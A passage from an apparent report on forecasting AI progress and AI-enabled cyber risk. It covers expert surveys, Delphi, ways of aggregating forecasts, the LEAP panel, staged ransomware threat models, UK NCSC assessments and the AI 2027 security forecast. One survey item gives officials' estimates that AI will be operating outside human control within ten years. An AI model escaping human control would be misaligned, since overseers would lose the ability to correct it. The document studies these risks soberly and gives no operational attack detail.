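The simplest method is to survey experts once and publish their answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe several weaknesses in earlier surveys of this kind. Most invited only researchers who had published at leading computer science conferences, and those who replied may have differed from those who did not. Some questions lacked clear resolution criteria, so nobody could score the answers. Respondents who are paid the same for good and bad forecasts also have little reason to think hard, or to report what they believe instead of what they would like others to believe. Finally, a single survey cannot show whether opinions are changing.

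The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts respond to each other's arguments without meeting. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a typical study. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down estimates, with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary, including the arguments behind the highest and lowest answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates converge or a set number of rounds is complete. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for them to defer to whoever is most senior. They can still feel pressure to agree with the majority, so a narrow final range may reflect this pressure rather than good arguments.

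Delphi is also slow and expensive. Three rounds usually take three to four months, and the experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. If the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow by 55% to 80% during a single study.

A Delphi study usually gives every expert equal weight. In Cooke's classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in 1991, the weights depend on how well experts answer "seed" questions to which the organisers already know the answers. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The organisers check how often the true values fall where the expert said they would, and how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can be right with a wide enough range. Experts who do well on both get more weight, and those who do badly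 can get none. Seed questions that test the right skill are hard to find. For example, an expert who knows how a released model scored on an obscure hacking test may be no better than others at foreseeing a new kind of intrusion.

In a forecasting tournament, people answer many questions about events due within months, and the organisers rank them by accuracy, using a rule such as the Brier score. According to Murphy and colleagues, most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The best forecasters stayed accurate over several years of the tournament, so luck is unlikely to explain their results. But their questions were about geopolitics and resolved fairly quickly, so relying on them to forecast technology decades ahead assumes that their skill carries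 over.

On public platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can register, make a forecast and change it when there is news. Metaculus publishes a running median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so the published forecast can change within days of a new model's release. It scores users once a question resolves. The drawback is that the organisers don't choose who answers, so the forecasters on any question are whoever found it interesting.

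A standing panel combines features of these methods. The organisers choose the members, as in a survey, but regularly ask them new questions and score their answers as the questions resolve.

### Turning five answers into one number

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028 and answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. There are three common ways to combine their answers.

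The mean is (1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 17.6%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%.

For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p is first converted to odds, p / (1 − p). The five odds are 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives 0.0835, and converting back gives

0.0835 / (1 + 0.0835) = 7.7%.

A press release could therefore give the panel's risk estimate as 5%, 8% or 18%, and each figure would correctly summarize the same five answers. Changing one answer at a time helps show why the figures differ.

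| Method | Original answers | Highest answer becomes 90% | Lowest answer becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6% | 23.6% | 17.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | 10.7% | 3.2% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer. One expert contributes 12 of the 17.6 percentage points, and a reader who sees only the mean would not guess that three of the five experts put the risk at 5% or less. The median, by contrast, would be 5% whether the two most worried experts had said 6% or 99%, so it doesn't show that two of the five see a serious risk.

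The geometric mean of odds is less sensitive to the highest answer but very sensitive to tiny ones. Lowering one answer from 1% to 0.01% changes the mean odds by about the same factor as raising it from 1% to 50%. Few experts can say whether an unprecedented event has a probability of 1% or 0.01%, yet in this example answering 0.01% instead of 1% more than halves the result. A single answer of 0% would make the result zero, whatever the other answers were.

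The best choice depends on why the experts disagree. If a planner thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the right probability, the mean is the correct figure to use. If the planner suspects that the 60% came from a misread question, the median is safer. Murphy and colleagues report that a simple median does well across many settings, and most of their published results are medians. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean. For an event that most experts consider unlikely, the full list of answers is worth requesting, because the methods can give results that differ severalfold.

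When experts forecast a date or a quantity, a single number leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. Each expert is unsure, and the experts also disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues measure both by asking for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and pooling the distributions. The total then splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

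Across their questions, the first part made up 49% of the total variation and the second 51%. Publishing only the range of experts' central estimates therefore leaves out about half of the variation. Pooling experts' distributions can produce a badly calibrated distribution even if every expert is well calibrated.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute began its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also put the questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

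Members receive five or six questions roughly once a month, with background data and written resolution criteria, and explain their answers in writing. Experts earn about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, and there are prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, while the median superforecaster spent 90. (Careful wording does not prevent every problem: the institute revised its report after a dispute over how it had framed one scenario question, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.)

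Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists completed a survey, and the remaining experts came largely through recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those first invited. Employees of top AI companies made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. The institute gives more weight to under-represented groups to correct for this, and says that doing so left its main results unchanged. This suggests that imbalances in affiliation, age and the other recorded traits did not distort those results much, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as an unusual interest in forecasting.

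The institute reports the median for each group separately. In 2025, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress and the public expected less still. The agreement between experts and superforecasters is somewhat reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because superforecasters can read what the experts publish.

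Because the panel keeps the same members, the institute can repeat a question and see whether people have changed their minds. With two separate surveys, a change in the average could instead mean that different people had replied. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

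### The panel's security forecasts

The cybercrime forecasts from LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 look less alarming when compared with recent growth in losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what would happen if AI progress through 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, producing systems that match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

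| Median expert's forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 | Growth per year from 2025 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion | 14% |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion | 22% |

Even under rapid progress, the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they did between 2022 and 2025. If losses kept growing at the recent rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. That is close to the $93 billion that experts gave losses a one-in-four chance of reaching or exceeding under rapid progress. Slower growth is plausible because high percentage rates are hard to sustain and defenders will have better AI too. But many panellists argued that AI favours attackers and that deepfakes and personalised messages would drive up fraud, which fits poorly with a slowdown.

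The $6 billion gap between the two forecasts for 2026 is also odd, because several months of the year had already passed when the panel answered and the scenarios differ mainly in what happens by 2030. Panellists may have assumed that AI was already doing more harm in the rapid-progress scenario. The 2026 total will be the first check on these forecasts, although it counts only the losses that victims report.

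The question about a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 came from the same survey. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The calculation that put the experts at 31% by 2035 gives about 35% for superforecasters, roughly the same as the public's median for 2050.

An accident with no attacker would count towards this forecast, and panellists named deliberate weaponisation by people less often than the leading causes, so it would be a mistake to use the forecast as a date for AI-enabled attacks. A hospital that wanted to know when to expect AI-assisted intrusions would need a narrower question.

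### A forecast almost overtaken before the survey closed

LEAP also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which allows a comparison between expert judgement and trend projection. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey launched, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among members of the public.

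On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Because a record can only rise, the public's median forecast was already too low. The other two groups' medians allowed for less than half an hour of further progress over more than seven months.

The experts' figure makes sense as a projection from an old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and there were about 8.4 months between the survey's launch and the end of the year:

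8.4 / 1.18 = 7.1 months per doubling

That is almost exactly the long-run rate that Kwa and colleagues had published a year earlier. With the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's results for recent models, the same starting point gives six hours by the end of December. The median expert's answer is consistent with trusting the longer trend, though some panellists may have reached their answers by other reasoning.

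The longer-range answers are harder to explain. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Eight hours is less than 1.4 doublings from METR's figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the horizon would reach it in early 2027 even at seven months per doubling. The experts' two medians are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens to about two and a half years or more as soon as 2026 ends. Any single panellist may not have expected such a slowdown, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people.

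A panellist could reasonably give a later date because they expected the result to be hard to measure, without expecting the ability itself to come any later. At the ratio Kwa and colleagues found, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 80% would have a horizon of 32 to 48 hours at 50%. That is longer than any task in METR's original collection, so METR might struggle to confirm that the model had reached eight hours at 80%.

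On this question, the superforecasters made more aggressive forecasts than the experts, as they did on major harm. In 2025, the small difference between the groups was in the opposite direction. Panel members who knew only the long-run trend and had no special knowledge of AI seem to have been at no disadvantage.

### What security professionals expect

None of LEAP's four expert groups is made up of people whose job is to defend networks or assess weapons threats. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed a group much closer to that description for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and the median length of service was ten years.

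The respondents are a convenience sample. The researchers invited people from their professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the respondents may be unusually worried about AI. They also expect much faster progress than LEAP's experts do. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything humans can, was 2032. LEAP's median expert said 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

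The wording explains some of the 18-year gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. For LEAP, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most panellists had to agree that it existed. But the two groups also differ in background and in how the organisers recruited them, and these surveys can't show how much each difference matters.

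Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and the answers clustered towards the two ends, so few were close to the median. The web summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, misreports this median probability as a share of people, saying that 33% of respondents expected the loss of control.

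Of those who answered the cyber questions, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers in the near term, although 88% also expected significant or transformational gains for defence. Both can happen if attackers improve faster than defenders. In biology, 33% said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of weapons development, another 37% expected it to within two or three years, and 12% thought it unlikely ever to do so. The cyber and biology sections were optional and open only to people with relevant expertise, so these percentages may be based on far fewer than 111 answers.

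They are also opinions more than forecasts, because "meaningfully increases" and "tilts the balance" have no resolution criteria, so nobody will be able to score them in 2029. They do show what officials are likely to assume when making decisions.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a study led largely from Berkeley, is also cited on this question, but it reviews published research rather than polling experts. It assessed how far AI had got in each stage of attack and defence. Attacks on people, such as phishing and voice fraud, were already happening on a large scale, but most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings. AI had helped defenders with testing and detection but had no demonstrated effect on developing and installing fixes. Guo and colleagues concluded that attackers would probably benefit more in the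 short term, and that a coordinated effort could later shift the balance towards defenders.

The argument about repairs is still persuasive, because installing them depends on people and organisations. The evidence about attacks is out of date. The strongest systems in the review, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, rarely solved expert-level hacking challenges. The professionals surveyed in 2026 reached the same conclusion, which adds a little support, though many of them will have read the same research.

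### Replacing the experts with language models

Lorenz and Fritz tried running Delphi with a language model instead of people, because human panels are slow and expensive. They give one model five personas, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence specialist and a compliance officer. Each persona makes an estimate and explains it, another instance of the model summarises the answers anonymously, and the personas revise their estimates. The final estimate is the mean of the revised ones. The process takes minutes and costs roughly a thousandth as much as a human panel.

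Risk analysts usually use Delphi to estimate quantities whose true values are unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on published scores from three hacking benchmarks. They hid one AI system's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the systems. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

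This is a good result, but the baselines were weak. For two benchmarks, the only simple baseline was the average of the other systems' scores. This baseline must fail, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest and hiding a low score raises it, so its predictions have a correlation of exactly −1 with the hidden scores. The third benchmark had a fairer baseline, the average score on the same type of task, which reached 0.79, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the two language models.

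Lorenz and Fritz then removed information to test whether the models were using it. On Cybench, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they hid the names and descriptions of the benchmark and the systems. Cybench was also the only one of the three benchmarks that was published before the models' training data ended. If the models had simply memorised its results, one might expect them to do better than this with only the numbers, although hiding the names would also make memorised results harder to recall.

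The last test compared the models' estimates with those of two panels of security experts from an earlier study by Murray and colleagues. The panels had estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed in developing malware with help from AI of various abilities, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points, which Lorenz and Fritz present as encouraging, but it must therefore have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1 differed from the first panel by 12.8 points. Its estimates were generally higher than the first panel's, while the second panel's were generally lower, so Opus and the second panel were probably almost 30 points apart. Nobody knows which panel was right, so the comparison may be better evidence of how much a human Delphi result depends on who is on the panel than of how well the models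 forecast.

Lorenz and Fritz also replaced all five personas with identical superforecasters, which moved the estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. They infer that the Delphi structure matters more than the personas' supposed expertise. But the underlying model could equally be determining the answer, with the procedure adding little. Either way, agreement among five personas of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers.

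Estimating a hidden score also differs from forecasting a date, because the hidden scores belonged to existing systems that mostly resembled the others in the table, whereas a forecaster has to judge models that nobody has built yet. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots on ordinary forecasting questions in every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, with a statistically clear lead in three of the four. According to the same analysis, claims that AI matches superforecasters are doubtful when they rest on questions already resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

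Lorenz and Fritz propose using language models to assist experts rather than replace them. People would estimate the most important quantities in a risk model, and language models would estimate the less critical ones and rerun the estimates when new evidence arrived. If a human panel met in January and a new AI model came out in May, the panel's assumptions could be updated then, without another three-month wait.

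## How do threat models and government assessments look ahead, and how have they fared?

Lorenz and Fritz want language models to keep the estimates that go into a threat model up to date. A threat model breaks an attack into stages and gives the attacker's chance of getting through each one. The analyst first estimates the risk without AI, then estimates which stages AI would make easier and by how much, and combines the results. This is useful when nobody has measured a trend, because a security expert can often judge one stage, such as whether a clerk will open an attachment, even if they can't judge the whole attack.

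### From stages to a yearly loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first systematic attempts to do this with numbers. The project came from SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. It covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and calculates the expected yearly loss from each:

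loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success comes from the stages. Murray and colleagues took these from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 categories, such as gaining entry, moving through the network and taking data out. They assume that an attacker who fails at any of the chosen stages fails altogether, so the chances multiply:

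P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

An attacker's chance of success at one stage depends on having succeeded at the stage before. Attackers who have got past the first defence are probably more skilled than average, or have found a weaker target, so they have a better chance at the next stage than attackers in general.

Take some invented numbers for a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Suppose the chances are 25% for getting in, 50% for running the malicious program unnoticed, 50% for spreading through the network and 80% for encrypting enough files to matter. Multiplied together, they give 5%. If 50 gangs each make 40 attempts a year and a success costs the victim $200,000, the yearly loss is

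50 × 40 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million.

Now suppose AI raises the chance of getting in from 25% to 40%, which lifts the overall chance to 8%. It also draws in ten more gangs, lets each make 50 attempts, and raises the damage to $220,000:

60 × 50 × 0.08 × $220,000 = $52.8 million.

The loss has grown by a factor of 2.6, although only one of the factors rose by more than 25%. Errors multiply in the same way, so if an analyst sets each of the four factors 50% too high, the estimated loss will be about five times too high.

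The example also shows why analysts look for bottlenecks. Making the encryption stage succeed every time would raise the loss by at most a quarter, because it already worked 80% of the time, whereas making entry succeed every time could quadruple the loss. Murray and colleagues did not ask their experts about stages that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

### Where the guesses enter

Expert judgement enters this model in two places. The first is the nine baselines, which describe attacks without AI. Murray and colleagues based them on police, government and industry figures where they could, but attackers publish little about their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. A security expert reviewed each baseline, and the researchers typically accepted the expert's suggested changes.

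The second is the step from a test score to a real attack, for which there are no data. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each factor, they asked security experts what it would become if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and everything easier. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to answer. The ransomware attack on small firms alone needed up to 50 estimates from each expert, because it has ten factors and five levels of task difficulty.

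Human experts worked through only that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five expert personas, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both the humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, and at some capability levels the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was more than ten times the model's. The nine humans could be the ones who were wrong, but eight of the nine results come from the model, which gave lower estimates of loss on the shared scenario.

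With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. They fell in espionage by top states and ransomware against large firms, but part of that fall is probably an artefact of the estimation method. The baselines included a small chance of very high values, which raises the average. The language model often replaced these baselines with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if nobody thinks AI makes the attacker worse.

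A model like this links a test score to a loss, but the forecaster has to get the date of that score from somewhere else, usually a projection. The highest level that Murray and colleagues considered was an AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview met half of that condition in April 2026, only about four months after their report, when it reached 100% on Cybench. Attackers would have had to wait for an equivalent AI until about October, if open-weight models trail the leaders by the 5.7 months that Lyptus estimated, as Clark reports.

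It is hard to check whether losses then rose as the model implies, because nobody keeps a yearly total for "ransomware against small firms by organised criminals". The model also leaves out any improvement in defences and assumes that attackers can get round every safeguard on the AI, and both choices raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues recommend their figures for comparing risks and ask readers not to treat them as a forecast.

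### Words that stand for numbers

Governments mostly express their expectations in words rather than numbers. In an intelligence-style assessment, analysts draw judgements from secret and public information and attach a standard phrase to each to show how likely it is. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the probability range each phrase stands for. Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is.

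The phrases can be scored using their ranges. The last two columns below show what each judgement would add to a Brier score, before averaging, if its probability were the middle of the range.

| Phrase | Range | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
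| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how solid the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst who calls something "likely" with low confidence means that the next piece of information might overturn that judgment.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has used these phrases in two assessments of AI. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the period to 2025. Its central threat model is a grid that rates, without numbers, how much AI would help three classes of attacker with five kinds of activity. Novices, for example, would get "significant uplift (from low base)" in phishing and passwords, but no uplift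 in moving through a network once inside. Unlike the probability phrases, the uplift ratings have no defined numerical ranges, so readers can't tell how much "moderate uplift" differs from "uplift".

The second, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. Its summary contains seven probability phrases, five of which are "almost certainly". One of those five judgements is that insufficient security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. This could hardly turn out false, so it would receive an excellent Brier score while giving planners almost no useful information.

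### Four judgements against later evidence

In May 2025 NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely to 2027. Sixteen months later OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws unaided. Finding and exploiting such flaws are among the hardest parts of an advanced attack, but an attack also involves other steps. NCSC did not explain whether "development" means building such a system or using one in an attack, or whether "to 2027" includes 2027. If building one is enough, the event has happened or come very close. Whether it has happened under the stricter reading, which requires an attacker to have used one, depends on what counts as advanced.

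Even a clear failure of this forecast would be weak evidence about NCSC's calibration, because "unlikely" allows a chance of about one in three. The next sentence is harder to defend. NCSC wrote, with no probability phrase, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", so anyone who planned around that sentence treated a 30% risk as zero.

**Flaws and exploits.** NCSC also judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI help in finding and exploiting software flaws. This was a change from January 2024, when it expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception and to give organised criminals only "minimal uplift" in malware and exploits. The newer judgement has held up best of the four. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced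 Mythos Preview, and about 2,500 in July, about five times that record. Many of these disclosures probably came from the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI started to repair important software, so they show that AI finds flaws but not how often attackers exploit them. The judgement also gives no measure of "most significant", so someone who cares mainly about fraud could still disagree.

NCSC's January 2024 assessment contradicts itself on how much AI would help novices with malware. The text says that any limited help with malware and exploits would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable. The grid gives novices a moderate uplift in the same activity, which is more than it gives organised criminals. Later evidence favours the grid. *The AI Security Landscape*, a statement by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers, reports that relatively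 unsophisticated criminals have made money by developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. A grader would therefore record a success using the grid but a bad miss using the text, because "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%.

NCSC's headline judgement in January 2024 was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. This prediction could not realistically fail, because NCSC gave no starting figure and no way to separate the effect of AI from other causes of growth in cybercrime, and reported losses were already rising quickly. NCSC also wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had put AI to effective use, so any rise would count as confirmation. If attacks had fallen, NCSC could still have argued that they would have fallen further without AI. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely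 underestimated*, a later press notice for a speech by its chief, restates the prediction as fact in nearly the same words.

Public announcements also tend to drop these phrases. The assessment said that better access for novices would "likely contribute" to the ransomware threat, which means a 55–75% chance of some contribution. NCSC announced it with the headline that the global ransomware threat was "expected to rise with AI". That is a different claim, because the contribution could be small, and the threat could still fall if the police broke up a few large gangs.

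NCSC could easily have made some of these judgements scorable. In 2025, for example, it expected the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, already down to days, to shrink further. This gave a quantity and a direction, so NCSC only needed to add a named data source and a date.

### AI 2027 and its security forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters now at AI Futures, gives dates and numbers in abundance. It follows a fictional leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through a race that ends in superhuman AI. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, worked out how good the companies' AI would be at hacking and how well they would protect it. These are his figures for OpenBrain:

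| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | Level 2 |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | Level 2 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | Level 3 |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | Level 3 |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | Level 4 |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | Level 5 |

The Cybench scores come from an S-curve fitted to earlier results. They are for ten attempts per task by the best model inside the company, which outsiders may not see for months. The hacking horizon resembles METR's time horizon, but Dean measured it by how long a task takes a team of five top professionals. The hardest Cybench task took the fastest human team 25 hours. Competition puzzles are easier than real hacking because they are guaranteed to have a solution, so Dean divided the 25 hours by five, guessing that a team facing a real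 target would have to try about five approaches. An AI that solves all of Cybench therefore gets a horizon of five hours.

Up to that point the forecast is fairly ordinary. The horizon grows from 10 minutes to 5 hours in two years, doubling every 4.9 months, which is close to the rate AISI estimated in February 2026. After that Dean had no test to extrapolate from, so he based the horizons in the last three rows solely on the scenario's assumption about how much AI would speed up AI research, a multiplier that rises from 2 to 1,000 during 2027. The horizon then grows 40,000-fold in a year, doubling about every 24 days.

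The Cybench forecast was slightly too slow. Mythos Preview solved every task on the first attempt about eight months before OpenBrain reaches 100% in the scenario. The five-hour horizon is harder to check because five hours for a team of five is up to 25 hours of one expert's work, and the longest of AISI's narrow hacking tasks takes an expert 12 hours. The models' success on those tasks is consistent with Dean's figure, but also with a horizon half as long.

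The security levels come from a RAND scale based on the attackers a company can stop. At level 3, a company has a 95% chance of preventing a top criminal group or an insider from stealing its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) within two months. Level 4 means stopping an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency, and level 5 means stopping a top-priority one with a budget of up to $1 billion. Dean expected short research secrets to be harder to protect than weights because an employee can memorize them, and forecast that OpenBrain would stay at level 2 for secrets through 2026.

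Dean based these levels on companies' incentives and on two small polls at AI security workshops. Of 27 people who answered in November 2024, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. In January 2025, ten people gave an average chance of 41.5% that a computing cluster on the scale of OpenAI's Stargate would meet level 5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because the scenario assumes faster progress and more government involvement, and he had OpenBrain reach level 5 at the end of 2027. That is a legitimate way to keep the story consistent, but readers who see "Level 5, December 2027" in a table can't tell that the people polled, on average, thought it less likely than not.

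Events up to late 2026 can't settle this part of the forecast. The scenario's main test, China's theft of OpenBrain's weights, comes in early 2027. A theft by criminals would be strong evidence against level 3 security, but a year without a known theft wouldn't confirm it, since attackers may not have tried or the company may not have noticed.

### Marking the wider scenario

In February 2026, AI Futures graded the predictions for 2025 in its AI 2027 scenario. For each measurable prediction, it compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. It found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, something the scenario placed 20 months ahead would take about 31 months.

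OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the initial speedup. Dean's hacking horizon in 2027 depends on this speedup.

The average also depends on how it is calculated. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so AI Futures averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but the group considers these figures a worse guide. For coding time horizons, it was unclear what the group had predicted. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of its model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which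 contained an error.

The group wrote that AI seemed very strong as a hacking assistant but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI reached the scenario's level of hacking ability earlier than predicted, while much else in the scenario ran late, so a single figure for the pace of AI progress was a poor guide to progress in hacking.

Outside reviewers rated the scenario's predictions more favourably than its authors did. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track a year after publication. Excluding those marked "emerging" or not yet testable, the share was 27 of 31 (87%). FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had studied the scenario's model before publication and expected slower progress, found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to events. The scenario's authors had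 moved their forecasts towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then back towards earlier dates in early 2026.

### Scenarios that carry no probability

In 2018, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley and the research organisation CNA wrote a very different kind of scenario, describing four versions of 2025. In the first, quantum computing spreads to criminals despite an attempt at a non-proliferation treaty. In the second, precise data removes the small ambiguities that social life depends on, so people adopt several digital identities. In the third, the internet splits between countries governed by technology firms and countries that treat it as an instrument of the state. In the fourth, companies hand their security to SafetyNet, an AI system that finds intrusions and repairs flaws in real time but requires constant monitoring.

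None of the four scenarios has a Brier score, because nobody gave them probabilities. Probabilities would not have helped much, since each scenario combines so many events that the chance of all of them happening was close to zero, and parts of several scenarios could come true at once. The writers wanted organisations to notice decisions they could take early. A fair test is whether someone who prepared for all four scenarios was better prepared for what actually happened, but this is much harder to measure.

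In *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, Merrill, who directs a research lab at Berkeley, and Weber, a professor there, reviewed the scenarios once the year arrived (Merrill and Weber, 2025). They credit the scenarios with expecting technology to advance in jumps, as generative AI did after 2022, and with treating chips and AI as national assets. They think the scenarios underestimated how far synthetic media would undermine trust in evidence. They were assessing their own centre's work, and a theme as broad as "advance in jumps" would fit most decades. SafetyNet, which they did not list among the successes, looks more accurate since AI companies began large campaigns to find and repair flaws in 2026, though businesses have not handed over their security entirely.

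Merrill and Weber say they could not have foreseen the pandemic or attacks through software suppliers. They call ransomware an "unacceptable miss" because the knowledge to foresee it was available. Ransomware grew because developers rented their tools to other criminals, who no longer needed to build their own. Merrill and Weber blame their focus on technology over economic incentives. An analyst using a staged threat model can make the same mistake by adjusting only the chance of success. Renting out ransomware mostly raises the number of attackers and the number of attempts. In Murray and colleagues' study, the language model's estimates differed most from those of human experts on these two factors and on damage.

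## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most forecasts about AI and security are too recent or too loosely worded to score. Forecasts of AI progress in general go back to 1950, and researchers have graded well over a hundred of the newer ones. There have been large errors in both directions. Many people expected human-level AI and capable robots too soon, while forecasts made since 2021 have often predicted slower progress on written tests than actually occurred.

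### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

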